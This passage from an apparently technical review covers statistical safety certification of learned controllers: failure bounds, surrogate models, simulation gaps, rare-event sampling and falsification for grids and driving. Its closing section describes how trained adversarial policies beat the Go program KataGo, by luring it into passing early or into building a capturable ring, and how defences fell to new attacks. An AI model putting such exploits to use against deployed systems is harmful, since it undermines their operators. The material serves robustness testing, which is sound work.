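Vincent and colleagues also tried a pass-or-fail test that uses only 10 runs to decide whether a four-legged robot keeps its body at a normal height in at least 70% of runs. At 80% confidence, the controller can fail at most one run and still pass. A controller with a true success rate of exactly 70% passes about 15% of the time, within the permitted 20%, but one with a true success rate of 90% passes only 74% of the time.

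Their last experiment involved choosing a controller for a simulated robot hand, which had to turn over an egg whose density and friction varied at random. The researchers ran each of 20 plans for the hand 30 times and picked the plan with the best bound. When they repeated this 500 times, the chosen plan's bound held less often than the stated 80%, because the plan had often been chosen on the basis of lucky runs. If all 20 plans were equally good, the confidence could fall as low as 0.8^20, or about 1%. Computing each plan's bound at 98.9% confidence fixed this, since 0.989^20 is about 0.8.

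The procedure that Zarei and colleagues used has a related weakness. It recomputes the confidence after every batch and stops once the confidence is high enough, without correcting for the repeated checks. If the true probability is very close to the threshold, the answer can be wrong much more often than the stated 1% or 5%. They ran each test 100 times, and in nearly all settings at least 98 of the answers agreed. In the hardest case, with the magnet, only 92 agreed at a nominal 95% confidence. That shortfall could be chance, since a procedure that is right exactly 95% of the time would give 92 or fewer correct answers in about one of every eight sets of 100 runs.

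Curcio and colleagues alternate between training a network and testing it. They search for a network that does well in a small set of scenarios, then test it on new random ones. They add any scenarios in which it fails to the training set and repeat the process, stopping when a network gets through a whole test without a failure or the computing budget runs out.

Curcio and colleagues do not mention correcting for these repeated checks. Their certificates probably hold anyway, because they require more than 1,000 scenarios without a failure, and 459 would be enough for a single check. A network that fails in slightly more than 1% of scenarios has about a 0.004% chance (0.99^1000) of passing 1,000 of them without a failure. Even with 200 such checks, the total risk of a false certificate would stay below 1%.

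The method needs a lot of computing. Training the humanoid controller took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, about 10,900 processor-hours in total. Ordinary training methods took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor but produced no certificate. Curcio and colleagues note that their training method, a random search over the network's weights, generally uses more computing than ordinary methods.

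They claim in their introduction that the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state". That would be a deterministic guarantee, but the certificate supports only the statistical claim that the humanoid falls, or scores below a stated minimum, in at most 1% of scenarios. Elsewhere they distinguish the two claims, explaining that they settle for a statistical solution because, for general nonlinear systems, no algorithm can always decide whether a controller exists that meets the requirements in every scenario.

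### A guarantee that depends on a surrogate model

Some campaigns combine sampling with proof. In *QuantiVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied Interfuser, an autonomous driving system, in the CARLA driving simulator. They separately examined five kinds of traffic situation, such as a car ahead braking hard or a pedestrian crossing the road. Four had versions at two locations, which made nine cases. Each run was defined by twelve numbers, eight of them for the weather and the position of the sun. Interfuser had to stay at least 0.2 metres from other road users throughout.

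Interfuser is too complex for existing proof tools, so Li and colleagues trained a much smaller neural network to predict, from the twelve numbers, the shortest distance that would occur in a run. This small network is the surrogate model. The argument from the surrogate to Interfuser goes as follows:

1. Simulate Interfuser in K random settings and record λ, the largest error in the surrogate's predictions. If K is large enough, then with 99.9% confidence the error exceeds λ in at most 1% of all settings.
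2. Use proof software to show that the surrogate's prediction minus λ is at least 0.2 metres in every setting.
3. Conclude that Interfuser can come closer than 0.2 metres only in settings where the error exceeds λ, which make up at most 1%.

The second step proves a deterministic result about the surrogate, but only sampling connects the surrogate to Interfuser, so the conclusion about Interfuser is statistical. The first step also requires fixing the surrogate before drawing the settings that determine λ, for the same reason that testers need held-out scenarios.

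Li and colleagues require K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 1) runs, where ε is the share of settings allowed to exceed the error bound and 1 − η is the confidence. For ε = 1% and 99.9% confidence, this is 1,582 runs. The zero-failure formula also applies, because using the largest observed error as a bound is the same problem as using the largest observed loss, and it requires 688 runs.

Using a surrogate doesn't lower the limit on failures. The K runs alone support the 1% limit if none of them breaks the requirement. Li and colleagues fall back on this result when the proof in the second step fails. They consider it much weaker, even though the failure probability and the confidence are the same.

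The surrogate is most useful for showing where the system is at risk. When the proof fails, the software splits the range of the most influential number in half and tries the proof again on each half. In one emergency-braking case, λ was 8.21 metres, so a proof would have required predicted distances of more than 8.4 metres everywhere. For settings with a high sun, λ fell to 1.32 metres and the proof succeeded.

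Five of the nine cases passed, at least in the weaker sense. In the other four, Li and colleagues found runs that broke the safety requirement. The large prediction errors also led them to a fault that the requirement did not cover, which was that Interfuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road in three of the cases that passed. These runs counted as safe because a stationary car keeps its distance from the car ahead. Similarly, a grid controller could pass a test for overloaded lines by cutting off customers, unless the requirement also counts loss of load as a failure.

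### From the test distribution to real use

Each of Li and colleagues' results covers one kind of traffic situation. Converting them into a failure probability for driving in general requires knowing how often each situation occurs and how its settings vary in real traffic. Zhao and colleagues found that most statistical work on autonomous vehicles avoids this problem by counting failures per mile.

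In mile-based testing, a vehicle drives real or simulated miles and meets scenarios as they come. This samples scenarios from the operational distribution, so the observed failure rate estimates p directly, but showing that accidents are rare enough takes millions or billions of miles. In scenario-based testing, testers set up difficult situations on purpose. They reach dangerous conditions much sooner, but their failure count doesn't determine p. It is also unclear when they should stop. They could try to cover every combination of conditions, but the number of combinations depends on how finely they divide continuous quantities such as speed.

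Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing isn't always better than random testing at finding and removing faults. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing ten such faults prevents 0.002 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Random testing tends to find the more frequent faults first, because the faults that appear most often in testing also appear most often in use. In their simple models, neither method was better under all conditions.

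Grid testers won't know the operational distribution exactly either, but they may be able to limit how wrong their version is. Suppose that no scenario is more than k times as likely in real use as in the test. The scenarios in which the controller fails are then, taken together, at most k times as likely too:

p in real use ≤ k × p in the test.

With 2,995 clean runs, the 95% limit for the test distribution is 0.1%. If k is 20, the limit for real use is 2%.

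The full factor of 20 can occur. If ice storms make up one test scenario in 1,000 but one real scenario in 50, and the controller fails in every ice storm and nowhere else, it fails in 0.1% of test scenarios and 2% of real ones. It has a 5% chance of completing all 2,995 test scenarios without a failure. To support a limit of 0.1% in real use, the testers would need a limit of 0.005% in the test, which takes about 60,000 runs without a failure.

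If some real scenarios never appear in the test, no finite k exists. Testers can set these scenarios aside and add their estimated total probability to the bound, as they would for conditions that a proof leaves out.

Testers can also test each class of scenario separately. Zhao and colleagues accept that such tests can support an estimate of p if testers know how likely each class is and how scenarios vary within it. Suppose a grid controller gets through 1,000 random line outages, 1,000 demand surges and 1,000 simulated attacks without failing. If the three classes are equally likely, the 95% limit is 0.1%. In a season with only outages, the other 2,000 runs don't count, and the limit is 0.3%. The formula with k gives the same answer, because outages are then three times as common as in the test.

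The testers may prefer to report a limit for each class, with 95% confidence that all three limits are true. Each limit then needs a confidence of about 98.3%, since 0.983^3 is about 0.95, and this raises each limit to about 0.41%. These limits don't depend on the mix of classes, so if the proportions of outages, surges and attacks change, an operator can combine the three limits in the new proportions without new tests.

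The 0.41% limit applies when the testers report three limits whatever the results. If they instead commit in advance to making no claim unless all 3,000 runs finish without a failure, they can claim a limit of 0.3% for every class. This works because any class with a higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in at least 95% of campaigns.

These results still depend on the distribution within each class, so the figure for attacks covers only attacks that a program draws at random.

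### The simulation gap

The factor k corrects for scenarios that are more common in reality than in the test. This correction is valid only if each scenario ends the same way in the simulator as on the real grid, but because of the simulation gap, some scenarios end differently.

Vincent and colleagues account for the gap between simulation and reality by adding a term, α, to the simulated bound on failure probability. The sum is a valid bound for the real system if its failure probability is at most α higher than the simulated one. For example, a simulated bound of 0.1% and an α of 0.5 percentage points give a bound of 0.6%. They tested this by computing bounds with one spread of starting states and checking them in the same simulator with a different spread. For values of α up to 15 percentage points, the bounds held at the promised confidence whenever the true difference in failure probability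 was within α.

These tests compared one simulation with another, so α was known. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that finding α for a real system may be difficult, and suggest using past experience or comparing simulated runs with real ones.

Comparing simulated and real failure rates takes many real runs. If the simulator shows almost no failures, testers need 299 real scenarios without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the real failure rate is at most one percentage point higher. Those 299 scenarios would support the 1% limit without the simulator. Collecting them on a single grid would take almost six years if each scenario lasts a week. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would take 57 years.

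Engineers can learn more from each real run if they compare a continuous quantity, such as the load on each line, instead of just success or failure. The argument is the same as in *QuantiVA*, with the simulator in place of the surrogate and the real grid in place of the simulator. Suppose engineers pick 299 past weeks at random, replay them in the simulator, and find that the largest error in any line's load is 4% of its capacity. They can then be 95% confident that the error exceeds 4% in at most 1% of weeks. Next, they test in simulation whether the controller keeps every line at least 4% below its limit. If it always does, then with the same confidence, the real lines stay within their limits in at least 99% of weeks.

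Grid operators already record this kind of data, so collecting it doesn't require putting an untested controller in charge. But the records show the simulator's accuracy only when human operators run the grid. A learned controller may switch lines into arrangements the operators never used, where the simulator's error could be larger.

With either comparison, the limit at 95% confidence can't go below about 3/n, where n is the number of real scenarios, however many simulated scenarios the testers add. For example, a million failure-free simulated scenarios and 299 real comparisons support a limit of slightly more than 1%. To get below 3/n, testers need other knowledge, such as a physical argument that the simulator's error can't exceed a certain size.

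Zhao and colleagues propose Risk Estimation Fidelity, a measure of how well synthetic test results agree with real ones. In the abstract of their accepted conference paper, they present it as a way to certify this agreement and make safety claims from simulation statistically defensible. In another version of the abstract, they call it an example and a first step. The modest description seems more accurate, since measuring agreement with real outcomes requires data on those outcomes, which are scarce when failures are rare.

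Developers can also add random disturbances to the simulator so that the controller learns to cope with some inaccuracy. Curcio and colleagues repeated their experiments with random errors, typically about 1%, in the sensor readings and motor commands. All the new networks they trained this way passed the check, but the score that the certificate guarantees fell from 6,482 to 4,722 for one two-legged robot. Such a certificate covers the disturbances the developers added, but it doesn't show whether a real robot differs from the simulator by more than that. Curcio and colleagues leave tests on physical hardware to future work.

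### Changes after the test

Even with well-chosen k and α, a bound describes the system only as it was when tested. Zhao and colleagues note that the usual statistical models assume a constant failure rate, which may not hold once developers update the software or the environment changes. They still consider the models a useful approximation.

On a power grid, the spread of learned controllers could itself be such a change. Suppose an operator tests a controller in a simulator where humans operate the neighbouring grids, and the neighbours later install controllers trained on similar data. After a disturbance, all the controllers might shift power towards the same lines within the same few minutes. The original test contains no scenario like this, so no finite k would extend its bound to the new situation. The operator would have to add the neighbours' controllers to the simulator and draw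 a new set of scenarios, and repeat this whenever enough neighbours change their controllers.

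## Estimating failures too rare for plain sampling

Plain sampling, in which testers draw every scenario from the operational distribution, becomes expensive when failures are rare. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, measure the difficulty by dividing the variance of one run's result by the square of its mean. A run counts as 1 if it ends in failure and 0 otherwise, so this ratio is (1 − p)/p. After n runs, the standard error of the estimated failure probability, as a fraction of p, is

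√((1 − p) / (np)).

If p is one in a million, estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million runs, about 100 of which fail. By the rule of three, setting a 95% upper confidence limit on p of one in a million takes only about 3 million runs, provided that none of them fails.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures frequent by drawing scenarios from a distorted distribution, and then corrects for the distortion. Write P(x) for the probability of scenario x in the operational distribution and q(x) for its probability in the distorted one. The testers take three steps:

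1. Draw n scenarios from q and run the controller in each.
2. Give each failure the weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x), which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. A scenario that is ten times as common in the test as in reality gets a weight of 1/10.
3. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by n.

The estimate is therefore (1/n) Σ w(x), summed over the runs that end in failure. It is correct on average because each failing scenario is drawn with probability q(x) and weighted by w(x) = P(x)/q(x), so it contributes P(x) to the expected value. This requires that the testers can compute P(x)/q(x), and that q(x) is above zero for every failing scenario that can really occur.

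Suppose a grid blacks out only if three particular lines all fail in the same scenario, and each fails independently in one scenario out of 100. Then p is 0.01^3, or one in a million. The testers raise each line's chance of failing to one half. All three then fail in an eighth of the runs, and each of these runs has a weight of (0.01/0.5)^3, or 8 × 10^-6. In 1,000 runs, about 125 end in a blackout, and the estimate is 125 × 8 × 10^-6 / 1,000 = 10^-6. Its standard error is about 8% of its value, so 1,000 of these runs give a slightly more precise estimate than 100 million plain ones.

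The gain is so large because the testers knew which lines mattered. If they also raised the failure chance of ten harmless lines to one half, the weights would vary widely with how many of them failed. Reaching a standard error of 10% would then take about 670,000 runs instead of 700. With twenty harmless lines it would take about 560 million, more than plain sampling needs.

### Splitting

Splitting leaves the probabilities alone and restarts the runs that come closest to failure. Suppose that a blackout happens in three steps: a line overloads, a second line trips, and the cascade spreads. If each step has a chance of 1 in 100 given the one before, then

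p = P(overload) × P(second trip | overload) × P(blackout | second trip) = 10^-6.

Testers run 30,000 scenarios from the beginning and save the simulator's state in the 300 or so that reach an overload. From these saved states they start 30,000 new runs with fresh random events, and about 300 of them trip a second line. A third round of 30,000 runs produces about 300 blackouts. The 90,000 runs give an estimate of p with a standard error of about 10%. In practice the error is somewhat larger, because runs that restart from the same saved state are not fully independent.

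Splitting needs no likelihood ratios, but it does need a simulator that can save and restart a run, and a measure of how close each run is to failure. It can miss failures that this measure doesn't capture. For example, restarting from states with overloaded lines will hardly ever produce a blackout that begins with a fault in the control-room software while every line is lightly loaded.

### Two studies of cascading outages

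Researchers have used rare-event simulation on power grids without a learned controller. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, treat a cascade as a series of stages. At each stage, the grid's current state determines every component's chance of going out next, and the run ends when a stage brings no new outage. The probability of a cascade is the product of its stages' probabilities, so they can alter the outage probabilities one stage at a time, a method called sequential importance sampling. They multiply each outage probability by a factor such as 1.5, up to a ceiling, and weight each run by the product of its stages' likelihood ratios.

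On a standard test grid with 300 substations and 24,000 megawatts of demand, 2,000 weighted runs gave almost the same probabilities as 50,000 plain runs for losses below 1,000 megawatts. None of the plain runs had a loss above that level. The weighted runs reached losses of 1,400 megawatts, which had an estimated probability near 10^-8.

Those smallest figures call for caution because a probability near 10^-8 could come from a single run. If a run contains 27 outages, each made 1.5 times as likely, its weight is about 1.8 × 10^-5. This leaves out a correction for the components that stayed in service, which Guo and colleagues treat as negligible. One such run among 2,000 gives an estimate of 9 × 10^-9. Guo and colleagues leave confidence bounds to future work.

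When the distortion was strengthened to a factor of 2, the runs reached losses above 2,000 megawatts, but the estimates for losses below 600 megawatts became less precise than those from plain sampling. On a model of a real Chinese provincial grid, the variance of the estimated probability was about 40% higher than with plain sampling for losses above 1,000 megawatts, but 20 times lower for losses above 3,000 megawatts. A tester therefore has to decide which size of blackout matters before choosing the distortion.

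Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, look for the small sets of outages that start a large blackout, which they define as a loss of at least 5% of demand. Random Chemistry is a search that works by shrinking a large set:

1. Pick 80 lines or transformers at random and simulate their loss. With so many out, a large blackout is almost certain.
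2. Try random subsets of 40 until one still causes a large blackout, then continue in the same way with 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5. If 20 tries at any size fail, start again.
3. Check all pairs within the final five, then all triples and so on, until a set causes a large blackout. No smaller set within it does.

One success takes about 47 simulations on a model of the Polish grid. The model has 2,896 lines and transformers, which form about 4.2 million possible pairs.

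Random Chemistry gives a failure probability, which a search that only collects failures cannot, because it also estimates how many sets remain to be found. It bases this estimate on how often the search returns sets it has already found, since frequent repeats mean that few new ones are left. For the Polish grid, the estimate settled at 540 dangerous pairs, and an exhaustive check confirmed that number. The estimate for triples was about 64,000.

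To estimate the total risk, the method multiplies the size of each dangerous set's blackout by the outage probabilities of its members, adds up the results, and scales the sum up to account for sets it has not found. Rezaei and colleagues needed less than a hundredth as many simulations with this method as with plain sampling to reach a stable estimate, and the two methods converged to similar values. They also found that halving the outage probabilities of three lines would cut the total risk by a third.

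The calculation assumes that lines fail independently. In the Polish model, a typical line is out for one hour a year, so the probability that three given lines are out at once is about 1.5 × 10^-12, or one hour in 77 million years. If a storm takes out those three lines for an hour once a century, the probability is about 770,000 times as high. Pairs account for 99.2% of the risk in the study, but that share could be very different where storms or shared equipment cause several outages at once.

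The method also assumes that adding another outage to a dangerous set doesn't change the size of the blackout. On the Polish grid, this assumption raised the total estimate by only 0.6%. Testers would have to check the assumption again for a learned controller, which might switch lines very differently in response to the extra outage.

The confidence intervals in this study were too narrow. After a million simulations, the 95% interval for the average loss was 50.07 to 50.36 kilowatts. After 20 million, it was 50.46 to 50.49, entirely above the first. Rezaei and colleagues attribute the shift to a better estimate of the number of dangerous triples. The difference is under 1% and harmless here, but an interval that omits a source of error can be wrong by far more. Their simulator also doesn't model voltage collapse or hidden faults in protection equipment.

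### Trained traffic for testing a car

People chose the distortion in the grid studies, but Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose it in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). The network controls the traffic around the vehicle under test. Most of the time, the other cars drive as they do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Each crash then gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio of all the moves that led to it. Because the method distorts only a few moves, the weights vary less than they did with the twenty harmless lines.

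Most moments in traffic are uneventful and contain nothing the network can learn about crashes, so Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data. In a trial where the network's only task was to cause as many crashes as possible, they removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned the task, while one trained on all the data did not.

For a simulated 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the crash probability in ordinary traffic was 1.58 × 10^-7. Estimating it to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about 190 million plain runs. With the trained traffic, it took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic made crashes 20,000 times as frequent, but most of that gain was lost because some crashes counted for much more than others in the estimate. The 91,000 runs contained about 290 crashes and gave the same precision as 30 crashes in plain sampling.

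The researchers also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and they calculate that plain testing would have taken over 20 million runs on each. In simulation, the weighted estimate agreed with the result of 234 million plain runs, but no such comparison was possible on the tracks. The tests varied the other vehicles and the road layout but left out weather and other conditions, so the crash rates apply only to the conditions tested.

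In one variant of the method, the network under training also generated its own training data. It caused more and more crashes as training went on, yet its weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues could see the error because they had the result from plain sampling, but testers who use rare-event simulation because plain sampling is infeasible have no such result to compare against.

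### When the sampler misses a failure region

Suppose that the gap between actual and forecast demand follows a bell curve. A controller blacks out the grid if demand is at least 4.75 standard deviations above the forecast, which has a probability of about one in a million. It also blacks out the grid if demand is at least 4.26 standard deviations below the forecast, because surplus power then overloads some lines. The probability of this is about one in 100,000. The testers know only about the first case, so they shift the bell curve upwards to centre it on 4.75 standard deviations.

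About half of the 10,000 runs end in a blackout. The weighted estimate is close to one in a million, with a 95% interval of about 5% either way, but the true failure probability is 11 in a million. More runs would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate, because the shifted distribution produces a demand low enough to cause the other kind of blackout only about once in 10^19 runs.

The estimate is still unbiased, meaning correct on average, because a run that reached the missed region would have a weight of at least 5 × 10^13, enough to make up for all the campaigns that missed it. But no real campaign would include such a run, so being unbiased is little protection here.

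*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error that testers compute from their runs probably stays much smaller. Testers who rely on this standard diagnostic therefore get no warning. Arief and colleagues argue that automatic methods carry the same risk. The cross-entropy method, for example, starts with a milder definition of failure, fits a distorted distribution to the runs that meet it, and repeats this with stricter definitions. If the early rounds find only one failure region, the later ones may concentrate on it. Splitting can lose a region in the same way when all restarted runs descend from similar states.

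A distorted distribution can make some scenarios more common only by making others less common. If the testers know nothing about where failures lie, any distribution they choose may sample some failure region no more often than plain sampling would. They can therefore rely on fewer tests than plain sampling needs only if they know something about the system, and a guaranteed upper limit on the failure probability requires that this knowledge be correct.

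Without such knowledge, testers can still get a valid limit by mixing in plain runs. If half of all runs come from the operational distribution, no weight can exceed 2, and the rule for a mismatched distribution applies with k = 2. With no failures in n runs, the 95% limit is about 6/n, the same limit the n/2 plain runs would give alone. When some failure regions are known, testers can estimate the probability of failure in those regions by importance sampling and use plain runs to bound everything else. In the example above, a million plain runs would produce about 10 blackouts with low demand, which would reveal the error.

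Arief and colleagues obtain a valid limit with fewer runs by assuming that failures are "orthogonally monotone". This means that if a scenario causes a failure, any scenario at least as severe in every variable does too. A controller that survives a demand of 40 gigawatts with 2 gigawatts of generation lost must then survive every case with less demand and less lost generation. After a first batch of runs, the testers can rule out failure in all scenarios milder than one the controller survived. They treat every remaining scenario as a possible failure and use importance sampling to estimate the total probability of these scenarios under the known input distribution. They draw a separate group of samples for each most likely way of entering the remaining region. The estimate is an upper limit on p, up to a controlled sampling error. If the first batch was small, the limit is loose but still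 valid.

The assumption that harsher conditions are always riskier is doubtful for power grids. When Rezaei and colleagues varied demand on a smaller test grid, the risk of very large blackouts was highest at about 70% of normal demand and fell at higher levels. At moderate demand, the cheapest schedule used distant generators and loaded the long lines heavily, while higher demand brought more local generation into use. Under a schedule that scaled all generators up and down together, risk rose steadily with demand. A learned controller chooses its own actions, and ordinary training does not ensure that it handles every milder case as well as a severe one.

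### Extrapolating from near-failures

Testers can also try to estimate the probability of a failure they have never seen. They record a continuous quantity in each scenario, such as the highest load on any line, and extend the pattern of the largest values. Extreme value theory supplies a standard curve for this. If m of n scenarios exceed a high threshold u, the estimated probability of exceeding a higher level b is

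P(X > b) ≈ (m/n) × (1 + ξ(b − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the tail's scale and ξ its shape. The tail is heavy when ξ is positive and declines exponentially when ξ = 0. A negative ξ implies a limit that no scenario can exceed.

Suppose that in 10,000 scenarios the highest line load exceeds 90% of capacity 100 times, and that σ is 2 percentage points. The estimated probability of a load above 120% is then about 3 × 10^-9 if ξ is 0 and about 10^-5 if ξ is 0.2. If ξ is −0.1, it is zero because loads can't go above 110%. With 100 values above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data are compatible with all three values. If none of the 10,000 scenarios exceeded 120%, simple counting gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.03%, and any lower figure depends on the assumed curve.

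Mandrioli and Maggio (2021), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, compared this method with two others on programs that adjust themselves while running. One program was a simulated medical service that chooses between unreliable providers. They ran 500 random tests of it and recorded the average number of attempts per request in each.

| Method | Result for the medical service |
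|---|---|
| Monte Carlo average | About 1.45 attempts, already fairly stable after 25 tests |
| Extreme value theory | A 0.37% to 0.92% chance of needing more than 1.9 attempts |
| Scenario theory | At most a 2% chance of needing more than 2.081 attempts, at 99.996% confidence |

The range in the second row comes entirely from the analyst's choice of how many of the largest values to fit. Fitting the curve to the 100 largest gave 0.92%, and fitting it to the 25 largest gave 0.37%. The theory has no general rule for which is right. In a second experiment, on video compression, this choice reversed the ranking of two methods. The first method seemed more likely than the second to exceed its own worst error so far when the fit used the largest 30% of values, but less likely when it used the largest 10%.

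Mandrioli and Maggio prefer scenario theory because it provides a confidence level and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. With a single quantity to bound, their scenario formula is the same as the zero-failure formula for plain random tests. At 95% confidence, the same 500 tests would support a limit of 0.6% instead of 2%. But for levels above the worst observed value, the method shows only that exceeding them is at least as rare as exceeding that value. Extreme value theory adds only an estimate of how rare those higher levels are, and that estimate depends on the same mechanism producing both the mild and the severe cases.

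In the video experiment, the researchers asked what would happen if testers had skipped one of five video resolutions because they expected tests at higher and lower resolutions to cover it. For one compression method, the worst file-size error at the skipped resolution was about 40% larger than the worst at any other. This is only indirect evidence about the risk of extrapolating beyond the tested range, because the skipped resolution was in the middle of that range.

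On a power grid, the mechanism can be expected to change when a line exceeds its limit, because the line may then disconnect and change the arrangement of the network. The load on each line depends on that arrangement, as well as on demand and generation. Rezaei and colleagues prepared their Polish grid so that every line stayed within its emergency limit after any single outage. Tests of single outages would therefore show only mild results, yet 540 pairs of outages cause the loss of at least 5% of demand. A curve fitted to the single-outage results would contain no information about what happens after a second line disconnects.

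Extrapolating line loads up to the first line trip is therefore more reasonable than extrapolating to the size of a blackout. Even extrapolating to the first trip is uncertain with a learned controller, which may act sensibly at every load that occurred in training and badly at slightly higher ones. Testers can partly check the extrapolation by fitting the curve to 10,000 scenarios, predicting how many of a million new scenarios will exceed some higher load, and then running them. If the prediction holds, the test supports the curve down to probabilities of about one in 100,000, since about ten of the new scenarios should be that extreme.

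## Deliberate searches for failure, and attacks

Testers who want to find failures, not estimate how common they are, can search for them instead of drawing scenarios at random. Engineers call this falsification. A program runs the controller in one scenario, measures how close the controller came to failing, and changes the scenario to bring it closer. It repeats this until the controller fails or the allotted computing time runs out. For a grid controller, the measure could be the smallest spare capacity on any line, and the program could vary demand, wind and the timing of outages.

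Some of these programs need no knowledge of the controller's internals. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, an optimiser that looks for settings in which trained game-playing agents fail. MADRID itself needs no training. Other searches train a second neural network and reward it whenever the controller fails. This takes more computation, but the second network can respond to the controller's actions during a run.

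A single failure, however the testers found it, refutes a deterministic guarantee as long as the scenario belongs to the stated set and the simulator follows the stated model. The same failure doesn't refute a claim that the failure probability p is at most 1%, because that claim allows some failures.

A search that finds no failures proves the guarantee only if it covered every scenario in the set, as when an operator checks all 248 single losses at one moment. A partial directed search doesn't even give a statistical bound, because the program chose each scenario based on earlier results, and 10,000 runs may all have tested the same small group of similar cases. Testers can keep a bound by starting the search with random scenarios from the operational distribution. If none of the first 299 random scenarios fails, they support the 1% limit at 95% confidence, but the directed runs that follow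 don't lower it.

### From found failures to a failure probability

A search finds some of the failing scenarios whose total probability is p. To calculate p, testers also need to know how often each of these scenarios occurs in real use and the total probability of the failures the search missed.

How often each fault causes a failure matters as much here as it did for the rare faults in IBM software, described in a study by E. Adams that Zhao and colleagues cite. Suppose a search finds 100 separate faults in a grid controller. If each causes a failure once in 5,000 years, together they cause one every 50 years. If one of them instead causes a failure every five years, together they cause one about every four and a half years. The search finds 100 faults in both cases. An optimiser that rewards closeness to failure ignores how common a scenario is, so it does not favour the five-year fault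 over the others.

If testers know the operational distribution, a search can still help them estimate p, for example by showing where to concentrate importance sampling.

### Random and adaptive attackers

Estimating how often a scenario occurs makes sense for storms and equipment faults, but it is much harder for attacks because the attacker chooses the scenario. An adaptive attacker studies the controller and picks the input most likely to make it fail.

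In the grid with 186 lines, an attacker who can cut any two lines has 17,205 pairs to choose from. If, for one starting state and demand, the controller fails for only two of those pairs, an attacker who picks a pair at random causes a failure with a probability of about 10^-4. A campaign of 2,995 random attacks would then have a 71% chance of finishing without a failure, and the testers could correctly claim that the failure probability under random attacks is at most 0.1%. But an attacker with a copy of the controller and the simulator could find one of the two pairs in at most 17,205 runs and use it to cause a blackout every time.

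The rule for mismatched distributions gives no useful limit here. The attacker always chooses a pair that the random test had a 1 in 17,205 chance of drawing, so k is 17,205, and multiplying the 0.1% limit by k gives about 17, far above the maximum probability of 1. Random testing would need about 51,500 runs without a failure to show at 95% confidence that no bad pair exists. Testing each pair once takes a third as many runs and shows with certainty whether one exists in the simulator.

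The simulated opponents in grid contests are mostly random. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes an opponent that strikes at random times, cuts a single line in each attack and favours heavily loaded lines. The organisers wanted it to be too unpredictable for entrants to adapt to, and mild enough to keep the contest realistic. Even a simple opponent can expose a weak controller. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports results from earlier contests in which one entry scored 58.21 without an opponent and 19.10 with one, on a scale where doing nothing scored zero. Three entries that had trained with the opponent lost between 10 and 29 points.

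### An attack on a superhuman Go program

Experiments with the board game Go have measured how often a trained attacker can defeat a controller that almost never fails in ordinary use. The controller, KataGo, combines a neural network with a search over future moves. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to defeat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see that network's weights.

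The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while the result can still change, and this attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

A new attacker, trained the same way against the protected version, learned to exploit a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%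 for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture.

The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go and beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. People had used KataGo widely since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Once they published the ring attack, other players used it against several leading programs. A loss rate measured before publication would therefore have been a poor predictor of the loss rate afterwards, even for an unchanged program.

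KataGo's developers and later researchers tried several defences. The first two rows below come from Wang and colleagues, and the others from Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

| Defence | Games lost to an earlier attack | Games lost to a newly trained attack | Positions per move against the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 | 95.7% | 4,096 |
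| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same training, to December 2023 | None | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few percent | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

Defending against a known attack took little compute, but every defence fell to a new attack. Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring that a human player would find only slightly different. The defences did increase the compute an attacker needed, and Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo impractical.

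The nine-round experiment also shows how an unsuccessful search can mislead. Three intermediate versions seemed fairly secure because the attackers trained against them won few games. The final attacker then beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. A separately trained attacker won only 4% of games against the last version when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. Someone who had run only that attack would have judged the program nearly safe, yet the final attacker won 42% even when the program examined 16 times as many positions.

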